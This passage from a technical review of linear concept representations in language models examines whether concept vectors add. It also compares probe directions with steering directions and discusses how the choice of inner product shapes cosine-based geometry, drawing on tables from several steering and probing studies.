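| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The scores in this table need to be compared with those in the shuffled columns. Llama's cosine is 0.94 with the real labels, but it is already 0.82 with shuffled labels because all of Llama's sentence vectors point in similar directions.

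All the gains over shuffled labels are statistically significant, but they don't establish that the concepts add. Shuffling destroys every relation between labels and vectors, so beating it shows only that a sum of label vectors predicts something, and a large interaction could remain. It would be useful to estimate a ceiling by splitting the sentences for each combination in half and measuring how well one half's average predicts the other's. The gap between that ceiling and the additive prediction would estimate what the sum misses.

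Part of the success may also come from how the vectors are made. The SBERT and Llama vectors are averages over a sentence's tokens, and an average is already a sum. For an untrained BERT network, the cosine was 0.988 with either real or shuffled labels, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that additivity emerges during training. But the untrained network already placed the true average among the five nearest 44% of the time, compared with 48% after two million training steps. Sentences with the same labels share many words, and even random weights probably preserve some of that overlap.

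The choice of measure also affects comparisons between layers. Guo and colleagues report that additivity in SBERT declines in the last layer, where the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. The share of true averages among the five nearest also falls, from a peak of 66% to 59%, but the advantage over shuffled labels grows from 0.11 to 0.29.

A large prediction error can come from incomplete or overlapping labels, as when the name of a theatre reveals its location, rather than from the network combining concepts in a non-additive way. But some meanings aren't the sum of their parts, such as "hot dog" and "give up", which Guo and colleagues mention. In word2vec, an older set of word vectors, adding the vectors for a root and its suffixes predicted the vectors for words such as "weightily" with an average cosine similarity of only 0.44, although this was still higher than for every shuffled version.

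### Steering two concepts at once

Adding two steering vectors v and w at the same layer changes the activation from h to h + v + w by construction, but their effects on the output may not add. Whether they do depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose steering alone and examples in the prompt alone each raise the log-odds of a behaviour from −4 to −2, which raises its probability from 2% to 12%. If the effects add in log-odds, applying both raises the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 50%. The interaction is then zero in log-odds but 50 − 12 − 12 + 2 = 28 percentage points in probability.

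The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to their persona experiments is additive in this sense. For steering strength m and N examples in the prompt, it is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to each persona. No term depends on m and N together. The formula therefore predicts how many examples it takes, at each steering strength, to make the persona's answer more likely than not. These predictions correlated with the observed numbers at 0.97. If steering had been much more powerful in long prompts, they would have been wrong. Within the range of strengths they fitted, this is good evidence of additivity, but it concerns two ways of strengthening one concept. Two different concepts might still interact.

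In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model less sycophantic and warmer at the same time. They conclude that the two steering vectors interfere when simply added. Their percentage scores allow a direct check, because the results for each vector alone give an additive prediction for the pair.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
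|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, predicted by adding the effects | 45.5 | 31.0 |
| Both, measured | 51.5 | 30.0 |

The prediction for warmth is off by one point and the prediction for sycophancy by six, so the effects of these vectors come close to adding. But the sycophancy vector on its own lowers warmth by 35 points. The "interference" here is mostly a side effect of a single vector, which is a different failure from an interaction between concepts. Ogasawara and colleagues reduced the side effect by changing coordinates so that they could set each trait separately. Warmth then reached 42% or 43% with sycophancy still at 51.5%.

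Larger combinations of vectors do worse. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined vectors for writing styles, such as rhetorical questions and a formal tone, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average score for a style was 16 to 40 points lower, out of 100, with two vectors than with one. With four, most methods produced no measurable trace of the requested styles.

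Additivity would predict some of that loss, since several of the methods average the vectors, which weakens each push. But styles also lost 16 to 29 points when the vectors kept their full strength, whether the researchers injected them at different layers or first removed the overlap between them. Coherence then fell to between 37 and 56 out of 100, well below the 75 that Subbiah and colleagues require. The combined push probably took the activations beyond the range in which steering works, so these results don't isolate an interaction between the styles.

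*GEMS* (2026) suggests that such collapses happen because the combined vectors make activations too long and because the vectors overlap. The three vectors it studies have pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87. Three vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosines of 0.8 add up to a vector of length 2.8, compared with 1.7 if they were at right angles. Most of that length lies in the direction they share, so each vector's distinctive part contributes relatively little to the sum.

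Adding vectors can work if these problems are avoided. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four Llama and Qwen models towards both another language and brevity, injecting each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. For example, when asked in English how vaccines work, Llama-3.1-8B gave a very short answer in German. Combinations were more reliable when the vectors were close to orthogonal, and less reliable at later layers, where language and conciseness overlap more. Kang and colleagues scored whether both changes appeared in a relevant answer. This tests the practical goal but doesn't measure the interaction, because both changes could appear even if each effect were weaker than it is alone.

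### Binding people to what they do

Addition should fail when the meaning depends on which things go together. "Alice eats the apple and Bob eats the pear" mentions the same people and foods as "Alice eats the pear and Bob eats the apple". If an activation were a sum with one term for each person and each food, both sentences would have the same activation, and no later layer could recover who eats what. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018) tests this with sentences such as "X is more Y than Z" and "Z is more Y than X". Any model that only adds word vectors performs at chance on this test.

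Treating each pairing, such as "Alice eats the apple", as a separate concept can preserve additivity, but a hundred people and a hundred foods would then need 10,000 vectors instead of 200. The activations for a new pairing could also no longer be predicted from the vectors for its person and food.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, measured the interaction directly. Each prompt gives four short facts, for example that Alice eats an apple and carries a pear, and that Bob eats a plum and carries a peach, followed by a question about one of them. Zhou changed the person in the question, the relation (eats or carries), or both. For each kind of change, Zhou averaged the shift in activations at the last token over many prompts, then added this average to activations from new prompts to see whether the model would answer the changed question.

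| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of interaction, share of joint shift | 54% | 59% | 51% |
| Intended answer, joint shift | 68.5% | 57.1% | 26.0% |
| Intended answer, sum of separate shifts | 43.8% | 44.0% | 18.8% |
| Same sum, rescaled to the joint shift's length | 35.3% | 31.7% | 14.1% |

The interaction is more than half as long as the joint shift, and leaving it out results in many fewer correct answers. Yet the person and relation shifts are almost orthogonal, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.13, so two concepts can have nearly orthogonal vectors that don't add up to their joint shift.

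Zhou's explanation is that the models locate a fact by its order of mention instead of by its person and relation. Each position in the list has its own vector, called an address, and the question moves the activation to the relevant fact's address. Suppose the four addresses are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 4. For the facts in the order above, the interaction between person and relation is 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. Swapping Bob's two facts changes it to 2 − 4 − 1 + 0 = −3, although the facts are the same. Interactions predicted from the addresses had an average cosine of 0.38 to 0.47 with the measured ones, compared with −0.02 when Zhou shuffled the positions. The explanation therefore gets the general direction of the interactions right but is incomplete.

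As with Othello, much of the linearity returns when the concept is chosen differently, here as the position of the fact being asked about rather than the person's name. When there are two facts, changing the question from Alice to Bob moves the activation one way if Alice's fact comes first and almost the opposite way if Bob's does, with cosines between −0.82 and −0.93. The shift from fact 1 to fact 2 is nearly the same for new names. In lists of four facts, adding such a shift made Qwen answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%, while random vectors of the same length almost never did.

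Zhou also reports that the shift from fact 1 to fact 2 plus the shift from fact 2 to fact 3 matches the shift from fact 1 to fact 3, with cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. This would be true by arithmetic if all three shifts came from the same texts, but Zhou estimated them from different texts. The result is therefore evidence that the shifts are constant, though it doesn't show that two concepts add.

Another option is to model interactions between features explicitly. *PolySAE* (2026) does this by adding terms for features that occur together to a sparse autoencoder's sum of feature vectors. On 27 combined concepts in GPT-2 small, steering with the resulting directions gave a mean rank improvement of 41.5 over ordinary autoencoder directions. A decoder with extra terms can fit its training data at least as well as one without them, so a comparison on unseen combinations would better test whether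 the interactions are real.

### Negation and logical combination

Negation is also hard to represent by addition, because "not" should reverse an effect instead of adding a fixed one. Truth and negation combine this way in activations. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) examines a related problem in the network's weights, namely what conditions must hold for a small weight change to carry over automatically to the logical consequences of a fact.

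A small weight update Δθ changes a statement's score by about φ·Δθ, where φ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. For every update that raises the statement's score to lower its negation's score equally, the negation's gradient must be −φ. Chang and colleagues found nearly the reverse in language models from the Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. The gradients of facts and their negations had cosines around 0.85, so an update that makes a fact more likely will usually make its negation more likely too.

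A sum can't meet the requirement. Suppose φ = u + v, where u depends on the things the statement is about and v on the relation between them. Negating the relation replaces v with some v′, and u + v′ has to equal −(u + v). Then v′ = −2u − v, so v′ would depend on u, but in a sum it can depend only on the relation. A product of u and v can meet the requirement, because replacing v with −v reverses the product whatever u is. Chang and colleagues prove that the gradients must be built from products of this kind if unrelated facts are also to remain independently adjustable. The product must also be the same for "Ann is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Ann's child", so if exchanging the names flips the sign of one factor, exchanging the relations must flip the sign of the other.

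Conjunction causes a worse conflict. Chaining two facts, for instance to find a grandparent, requires joining them with "and". Suppose a rule F gives the gradient of "p and q" from the gradients of p and q. Chang and colleagues assume that F respects every linear dependence among gradients, since small updates can reveal only those dependences, and they show that F must then be linear in each argument. Now suppose p has gradient φ and "not p" has gradient −φ. "P and p" means p, so F(φ, φ) = φ. "Not p and not p" means "not p", so F(−φ, −φ) = −φ. But linearity in each argument makes the two minus signs cancel, giving F(−φ, −φ) = F(φ, φ) = φ. So φ must equal −φ, which means φ is zero and small updates can't change the statement's score.

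Language models may still be able to learn conjunctions, because the theorem requires the logic to hold for every possible update direction, and the gradients change over many training steps. The theorem also concerns weights, so it doesn't rule out any particular code in the activations. It matters for linear encoding because differentiability gives every statement a gradient but doesn't make the gradients of related statements fit together logically.

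Steering methods can combine concepts without adding vectors. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) represents each concept as a multidimensional subspace and defines AND and NOT operations on these subspaces. AND keeps the directions that two concepts share, and it is informative for related topics such as abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose subspaces overlap by about 0.50. NOT keeps the directions outside a concept's subspace, which is different from denying a statement.

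## Whether the direction that reads a concept also changes it

So far, a concept's direction has meant either the weights of a probe or the difference between two class means. Many researchers treat the two as interchangeable. They train a probe to detect a concept, then steer by adding the probe's weights to the activation. If a concept has one direction, it seems the same direction should both read the concept and change it.

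Neither smoothness nor high dimension guarantees that the direction that reads a concept matches the direction that changes it, so a claim that they match could be false. A slight positive effect from steering with a probe's weights is weak evidence for the claim, because about half of all vectors would have one. The cosine between the two directions, the obvious measure of agreement, can be low even when the encoding is perfectly linear.

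### Two directions in a linear world

Suppose a concept always shifts the activation by the same vector v, and everything else about the text, including other concepts, adds noise. The covariance matrix S of this noise records how much each entry of the activation varies within a class and how much the entries vary together. The average score w·h of a probe then differs between the two classes by w·v, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of √(wᵀSw). The best probe makes the first number as large as possible relative to the second. It is proportional to

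w = S⁻¹v,

which statisticians call the Fisher discriminant. The change itself is v.

Take S = diag(9, 1) and v = (3, 1). The concept moves the first entry three times as far as the second, but the first entry is also much noisier. The best probe is therefore proportional to (1/3, 1), which gives the first entry only a third of the weight of the second. The cosine between probe and shift is

(3 · 1/3 + 1 · 1) / (√10 · √(10/9)) = 0.6,

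an angle of 53 degrees. If the noise is normally distributed, the probe has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for reading along v. But a step along the probe of the same length as v moves the activation by (1, 3), whereas a real change in the concept moves it by (3, 1).

The cosine falls to 0.07 when S = diag(900, 1) and v = (30, 1), although the encoding is exactly as linear as before. The two directions coincide only if v is an eigenvector of S, for example when the noise is equally large in all directions.

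Neuroscientists had the same problem when they used classifiers to locate brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). A surgeon who took these weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that half of it comes from the second sensor. As in the happy cat example, the second weight is there to cancel something else.

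Their remedy converts a probe w into an activation pattern a, which describes how the activation changes as the probe's score rises:

a = Σw / Var(w·h),

where Σ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled. In the example with v = (3, 1) and equally common classes, Σw is (4.5, 1.5) and the variance of the score is 3, so a = (1.5, 0.5). The two classes differ by 2 in average score, and 2a is (3, 1), which is v again.

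This conversion doesn't correct for a badly chosen probe. Haufe and colleagues point out that the pattern is only as correct as the model of the data that the probe provides. If positive reviews also tend to be longer, the pattern will mix sentiment with length.

Sadeghi and Becker show that for the exact discriminant w, Σw is always a multiple of the difference between the class means. This holds for any two groups of activations, however the network encodes the concept, so a match between a converted discriminant and the mean difference of the same texts is not evidence about the encoding. The comparison is informative when the shift comes from another source, such as pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, or a search for the vector that best changes the output.

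Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, ran such a test on image networks. They inserted concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how each image's activation changed. They then compared these true shifts with a trained classifier's weights and with the activation pattern, which for yes-or-no labels is the difference between the two classes' mean activations. On three datasets, and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true shifts, while the classifier's weights separated the classes better.

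The alternative is to compare the directions' effects, which requires a fair way to set the size of each push. Suppose the later layers read the concept with the best probe, (1/3, 1). A step of (1, 3), which lies along the probe's direction, raises their score by 3.3, while v, which has the same length, raises it by only 2. The probe's direction therefore steers better per unit of length, but this step moves the second entry by three standard deviations, whereas v moves each entry by one. If distance is measured in standard deviations, v reaches any given score with the smallest departure from ordinary activations. A comparison of steering directions is therefore hard to interpret unless it fixes how much each push may disturb the model.

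### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker built their experiment around such a limit. They studied LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little before the middle, and compared a whole family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the class means, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is small, the direction corrects fully for the noise, as the discriminant does. When λ is very large, S hardly matters and the direction is the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker give λ in units of τ, the average variance per entry within a class. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 5, and raising λ from 0 to τ raises the cosine with v from 0.6 to 0.94.

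Some such term is unavoidable in practice. With fewer texts than dimensions, the estimated S has no inverse.

For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with answers labelled true or false. They measured steering by how much it raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they cut Yelp reviews to 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was" and measured the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. They measured the side effect as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and compared all directions with the side effect held equal.

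In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe lay near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect.

They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did. The two groups of directions partly overlapped in four of those 59, which their counting rule allowed. The one exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

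When they steered by rotating the activation towards the vector instead of adding the vector, the separation still held in all four cases where the rotation produced the required side effect.

How well a probe's direction steers is less certain, because it depends on the texts used to estimate the direction. For sentiment, the direction at λ = τ steered 76% to 100% as strongly as the mean difference, and some intermediate directions beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%. But these directions were estimated from up to 120 words of each review, and the steering prompts were much shorter. When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts instead, the direction at λ = τ steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. Part of the apparent gap between reading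 a concept and changing it can therefore come from using different texts for each.

To test whether the geometry explains the results, they predicted each direction's effect. If only the part of a push along Δμ affects the output, the effect should be proportional to the direction's cosine with Δμ times the largest push the side-effect limit allows. The table gives effects as a share of the mean difference's effect.

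| | Predicted, λ = τ | Measured, λ = τ | Predicted, λ = 10τ | Measured, λ = 10τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.27 |

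The prediction is good for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen but too low in the other cases, where a component orthogonal to Δμ must also contribute to the steering effect. This isn't evidence against linear encoding, because the same thing can happen in a perfectly linear network. If later layers read the concept with weights that differ from v, as an efficient linear readout would, then changes orthogonal to v can alter their score for it.

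Gemma's mean difference is an extreme case, since it steers both truthfulness and sentiment but is nearly useless as a probe for them, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63. Covariance can also produce this result, because activations may vary so much along v for other reasons that the concept's shift is hard to see in a single text, even though adding v still steers the model.

The two roles were less clearly separate for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question at all. Sadeghi and Becker pushed the models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, the mean difference raised the rate of abstention by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1, so the probe's effect isn't just the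 result of pushing the model in an arbitrary direction.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

If two models encode a concept in corresponding ways, a direction found in one should work in the other. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on Wikipedia sentences, without concept labels. They then used these maps to transfer probes and mean differences, with a different formula for each because the two transform differently under a linear map.

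A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's own performance above chance. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. It kept less than the probe did in 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, with two concepts each). The models therefore seem more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

The evidence for this is modest. An AUROC near its ceiling makes losses look small. On a scale without a ceiling, the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the separation between classes, though they still did better than the mean differences in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts much worse than the neutral ones, which may account for some of the lost steering. All 12 cases come from three models, so they aren't independent. Under the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set beforehand, one case showed sharing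 of the probe only, two showed sharing of both, and nine were inconclusive.

The transfers into Gemma are a good reason to distrust raw cosines. The sentiment vectors transferred from the other two models had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had about 70% of its steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference apparently lies in directions that have little to do with sentiment and that the transferred vectors leave out.

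### Perfect detection and a cosine of 0.12

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared reading and steering for two behaviours of Gemma 2-2B-it, which has 26 layers. The first was output format. When asked for data in JSON, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. The researchers subtracted the output layer's vector for the code-block marker from its vector for an opening brace. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction separated the two formats almost perfectly. Adding the direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from the answers to all 32 test questions, which none of 100 random directions did.

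The same vector can be used both to read the format and to change it. But the softmax formula nearly guarantees this close to the output, so the result provides little evidence about how earlier layers encode the format. A direction built from the mean activations with and without code markers was almost at right angles to the first vector.

The second behaviour was making up answers about things that don't exist, as in "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onward, a linear probe distinguished 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, with each question tested on a probe trained without it. One attention head separated obscure real entities from famous ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so the signal seems to reflect how well the model knows an entity and not only whether its name looks odd. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the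 questions about invented entities.

Galeone and colleagues built two detectors. One was the difference between the mean activations for invented and real entities. The other was the output vectors of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus those of confident ones, such as "Paris". To control the model's behavior, they used a refusal direction, built in the same way from words such as "cannot" and "Yes". The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the word-based detector and −0.06 with the mean-difference detector. Two random vectors with this many dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

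The choice of words may account for most of the cosine of 0.12, and for its stability. The cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and barely changed with instruction tuning, which Galeone and colleagues take as a stable feature of how language models separate knowing from acting. But the word lists for the two directions overlap. "I" is on the promoted side of both, "The" is on the opposed side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the words had output vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

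The steering results are mixed too. Adding the mean-difference detector made the model invent answers more often. Adding the word-based detector cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, so it gave some control over the behaviour. In a small trial with 20 invented entities, the detector raised refusals from 60% to 85%, while the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it raised them to 80%. Galeone and colleagues then turned the detector 15 degrees towards refusal and tested it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. They did not report results for the unrotated detector on the same questions, so the rotation may not have caused the increase.

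Their most useful finding is that the two detectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.11, even though both separate the classes almost perfectly, so more than one direction detects invented entities.

Even when a concept's shift is constant and every relation in the network is linear, a direction can detect the concept almost perfectly but give very little control over it. Suppose a concept shifts each of 100 entries by 10, and each entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any single entry then detects the concept almost without error. Detectors based on different entries are at right angles to each other, and each has a cosine of only 0.1 with the true shift. If later layers weigh all the entries equally, moving one entry by 10 produces a hundredth of the concept's effect.

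Steering vectors aren't unique either. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner's finding of more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induce the same behaviour. In Nadaf's own experiments, steering vectors extracted with one wording of a task often worked with another. After accounting for the task, the cosine between the vectors for the two wordings explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in success.

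Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between detector and controller doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered, though they had at first hoped it would. The cosine between the mean-difference detector and the controlling direction was near chance both for format, which they could steer completely, and for invented entities. The two behaviours differed instead in how well the controlling direction worked as a detector. Its AUROC was about 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented entities.

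This functional test is better than a cosine, but Gemma's mean differences would fail it even though they steer the model, so it needs the same correction for noise. Haufe and colleagues note that their conversion also works in reverse. A researcher can therefore find a vector by its effect on the output, multiply it by the inverse covariance and check whether the resulting probe detects the concept in new texts. If the vector is the concept's shift, this gives the best linear probe. The algebra does not guarantee that the probe will succeed when the vector came from a search that never used the labels.

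*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tries to predict steering from the training activations alone. Its starting hypothesis is that steering is more reliable when the two classes are more clearly separated, and one of its measures compares the mean difference with the variance within each class. The choice of measure matters because Gemma's classes are easy to separate with the right probe but almost impossible to separate along the mean difference.

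### Noise, unused information or a curved code

A probe may read a concept well but steer badly for at least three reasons. Correlated noise may have tilted the probe's direction away from the shift that changes the concept. The information may be present but have no effect on the model's later computation. Or the encoding may be non-linear, so that no single shift works for all texts.

Correlated noise is the explanation least damaging to a claim of linear encoding, and it accounts for much of what Sadeghi and Becker found. If it is the cause, steering along the mean difference should change the concept even when steering along the probe's weights doesn't, as happened for truthfulness in the middle layers of LLaMA and Qwen. Correlated noise can't explain cases where the mean difference also fails.

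In the models' upper layers, a concept can be readable even when steering along its direction has little effect. At layer 28 of 32 in LLaMA, the best probe still detects true answers with an AUROC of 0.94. But steering along the mean difference moves the answer margin by only 0.011, compared with 0.455 at layer 10, even though the limit on side effects was looser at layer 28. No other direction in the family did much better. The model has probably already used the information about whether the answer is true by then, and the remaining trace has little influence. Sentiment steering in LLaMA stays strong up to the same layer, so the method still works there.

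Erasure is a more direct test for unused information. If removing the concept from the activations doesn't affect the behaviour, the model wasn't using it there. Galeone and colleagues removed the component along their word-based detector. The model's next word for "Norlandia" hardly changed, and they conclude that the output doesn't depend on the signal. But they had shown that a nearly orthogonal direction carries the same information, and removing one detector leaves the other almost intact. To support their conclusion, an erasure has to remove everything that any linear probe could use.

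*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied "overthinking" in medical questions, where Llama-3.1-8B usually gets a question right but gets it wrong in a particular long chain of reasoning. A linear probe detected overthinking with 71.6% accuracy, which is significant but only about five points better than always guessing the more common class. None of 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors improved the model's answers. However, erasing the signal with a purpose-built method lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect.

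So the information was not simply unused. Liu concludes that it is entangled with the computation that answers the question, since up to 88% of the overthinking direction coincides with a general direction for being right or wrong. Non-linear probes recognised overthinking no better than linear ones, which gives no evidence that the model encodes it non-linearly. Steering might also fail for a simpler reason. The probe read the activation after the model had finished its answer, and at the end of the question its accuracy was only 54%, where chance is 50%. Much of what it detected may have been an effect of an error already made, and changing that effect would not supply the missing medical reasoning.

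Conversely, a direction can steer a model without reading the concept. Nadaf studied function vectors, which are mean differences in activations between prompts that contain worked examples of a task and prompts that don't. Adding such a vector can make a model give antonyms or past tenses without examples. To read the activations, Nadaf applied the model's output layer to them at each earlier layer, a method called the logit lens. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered but the lens could not find the right answer at any layer. In only three, the lens found the answer but the vector did not steer. Accuracy of 10% counted as success in both cases, which is a low bar.

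A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, and Nadaf takes this as a sign that the model had encoded it non-linearly. That conclusion would follow only if a fully trained linear probe failed on the same activations, because the logit lens reads along fixed directions that suit the last layer. In addition, the vector sets the task, while the lens tests for the answer, so an activation could easily have a linear direction for "give the opposite" before it contains the word "cold" in any form.

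When a concept's encoding is really non-linear, the effect of adding v depends on the starting point. This happens in the half-circle, even though its linear readout is almost perfect. If correlated noise is the only problem, adding v works from every starting point. Researchers should therefore measure the effect on each text before averaging. A good average doesn't establish linear encoding, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes that directions that only partly meet the criteria for it are often good enough for steering.

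The experiment that best separates the three explanations uses the model's own activations. The experimenter takes two texts that differ only in the concept, copies the activation from one into the other at the same layer and position, and checks whether the output changes to match. The experimenter then replaces the copied activation with the original activation plus the average shift v, without rescaling v, and finally erases all linear information about the concept.

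| Intervention | Correlated noise | Present but unused | Non-linear encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the matched text | Output changes | No change | Output changes |
| Add v at its natural length | Output changes from every start | No change | Effect depends on the start |
| Erase all linear information | Output changes | No change | Output may stay the same |

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets up the first two steps for function vectors. It starts from a shuffled prompt and takes the replacement activation from the corresponding correct prompt. It also rescales the steering vector to the length of the difference between the two activations. This matters because researchers usually choose the strength that steers best, even if it exceeds the natural spread. If a vector works only at such strengths while the copied activation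 works as it is, the vector changes the output without reproducing the change that the concept makes.

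## What choice of inner product makes the geometry meaningful

Many of the results so far are cosines, and every cosine depends on an inner product. The Euclidean inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It therefore treats the entries of an activation as perpendicular axes with a common unit, which a network's outputs may not justify.

### The same outputs with different angles

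Replacing the activation h that enters the softmax with Ah, and every token vector γ with A⁻ᵀγ, leaves every score h·γ, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Here A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse. As in the earlier change of units, shifts and probes transform differently, with a shift v becoming Av and a probe w becoming A⁻ᵀw. The probe's reading of the shift stays the same, because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v, but cosines usually change. The table shows what happens to two concepts when A multiplies the first entry by ten.

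| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (10, 1) and (10, −1) |
| Cosine between shifts | 0 | 0.98 |
| Probes | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) |
| Cosine between probes | 0 | −0.98 |
| Probe's reading of its own concept's shift | 2 | 2 |
| Probe's reading of the other concept's shift | 0 | 0 |

The two concepts now have nearly parallel shifts and nearly opposite probes, yet the model behaves exactly as before. Park and colleagues (2023) point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value under each labelling. The starting weights or the optimiser might still make some labellings more likely, but that would need separate evidence.

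### How to make any concepts orthogonal

A different inner product can undo the distortion. The general form is ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix and xᵀMx > 0 for every nonzero x. In the Euclidean case, M is the identity matrix.

M allows too much freedom, because for any linearly independent concept vectors, some choice of M makes them all orthogonal. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are almost parallel, with a Euclidean cosine of 0.995, but their inner product is zero if M has the rows (1, −10) and (−10, 200). In general, let V be a matrix whose columns are the concept vectors, plus any further columns needed to make it square and invertible. If M = (VVᵀ)⁻¹, then VᵀMV is the identity matrix, so the vectors are orthogonal.

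In 4,096 dimensions, one can choose an inner product that separates up to 4,096 concepts at once, including meaningless ones. The existence of such an inner product is therefore no evidence about the network. The inner product is informative only if it comes from something other than the concepts being tested.

### Word pairs and separable concepts

Park and colleagues base their choice of inner product on what it means to change one concept and nothing else. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the concept has a direction among the token vectors, then γ_queen − γ_king, γ_woman − γ_man and the differences for all other such pairs are positive multiples of one vector u.

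"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines two concepts as causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change from English to both languages at once.

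A steering vector v for gender should raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and leave those of "roi" over "king" alone. Because the softmax makes log-odds linear in h, this amounts to two conditions on the steering vector for a concept W:

v_W·u_W > 0, and v_W·u_Z = 0 for every concept Z separable from W.

Neither condition needs a special inner product. Each multiplies a shift by a vector that behaves like a probe, so changing coordinates doesn't affect either condition. The conditions also show that u is often the wrong vector to add. If the directions for gender and French overlap, as those for "happy" and "cat" did earlier, adding the gender direction also makes French words more likely.

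Park and colleagues then look for a causal inner product, meaning one in which separable concepts are orthogonal, so that u_WᵀMu_Z = 0. Given such an M, the vector Mu_W meets both conditions on v_W. If the directions of W and d − 1 concepts separable from it span the space, only one direction meets the conditions, so v_W must be a positive multiple of Mu_W. This theorem connects probing with steering. The vector u_W is a probe, because h·u_W is proportional to the log-odds of any word pair for W, and multiplying u_W by M gives the steering vector.

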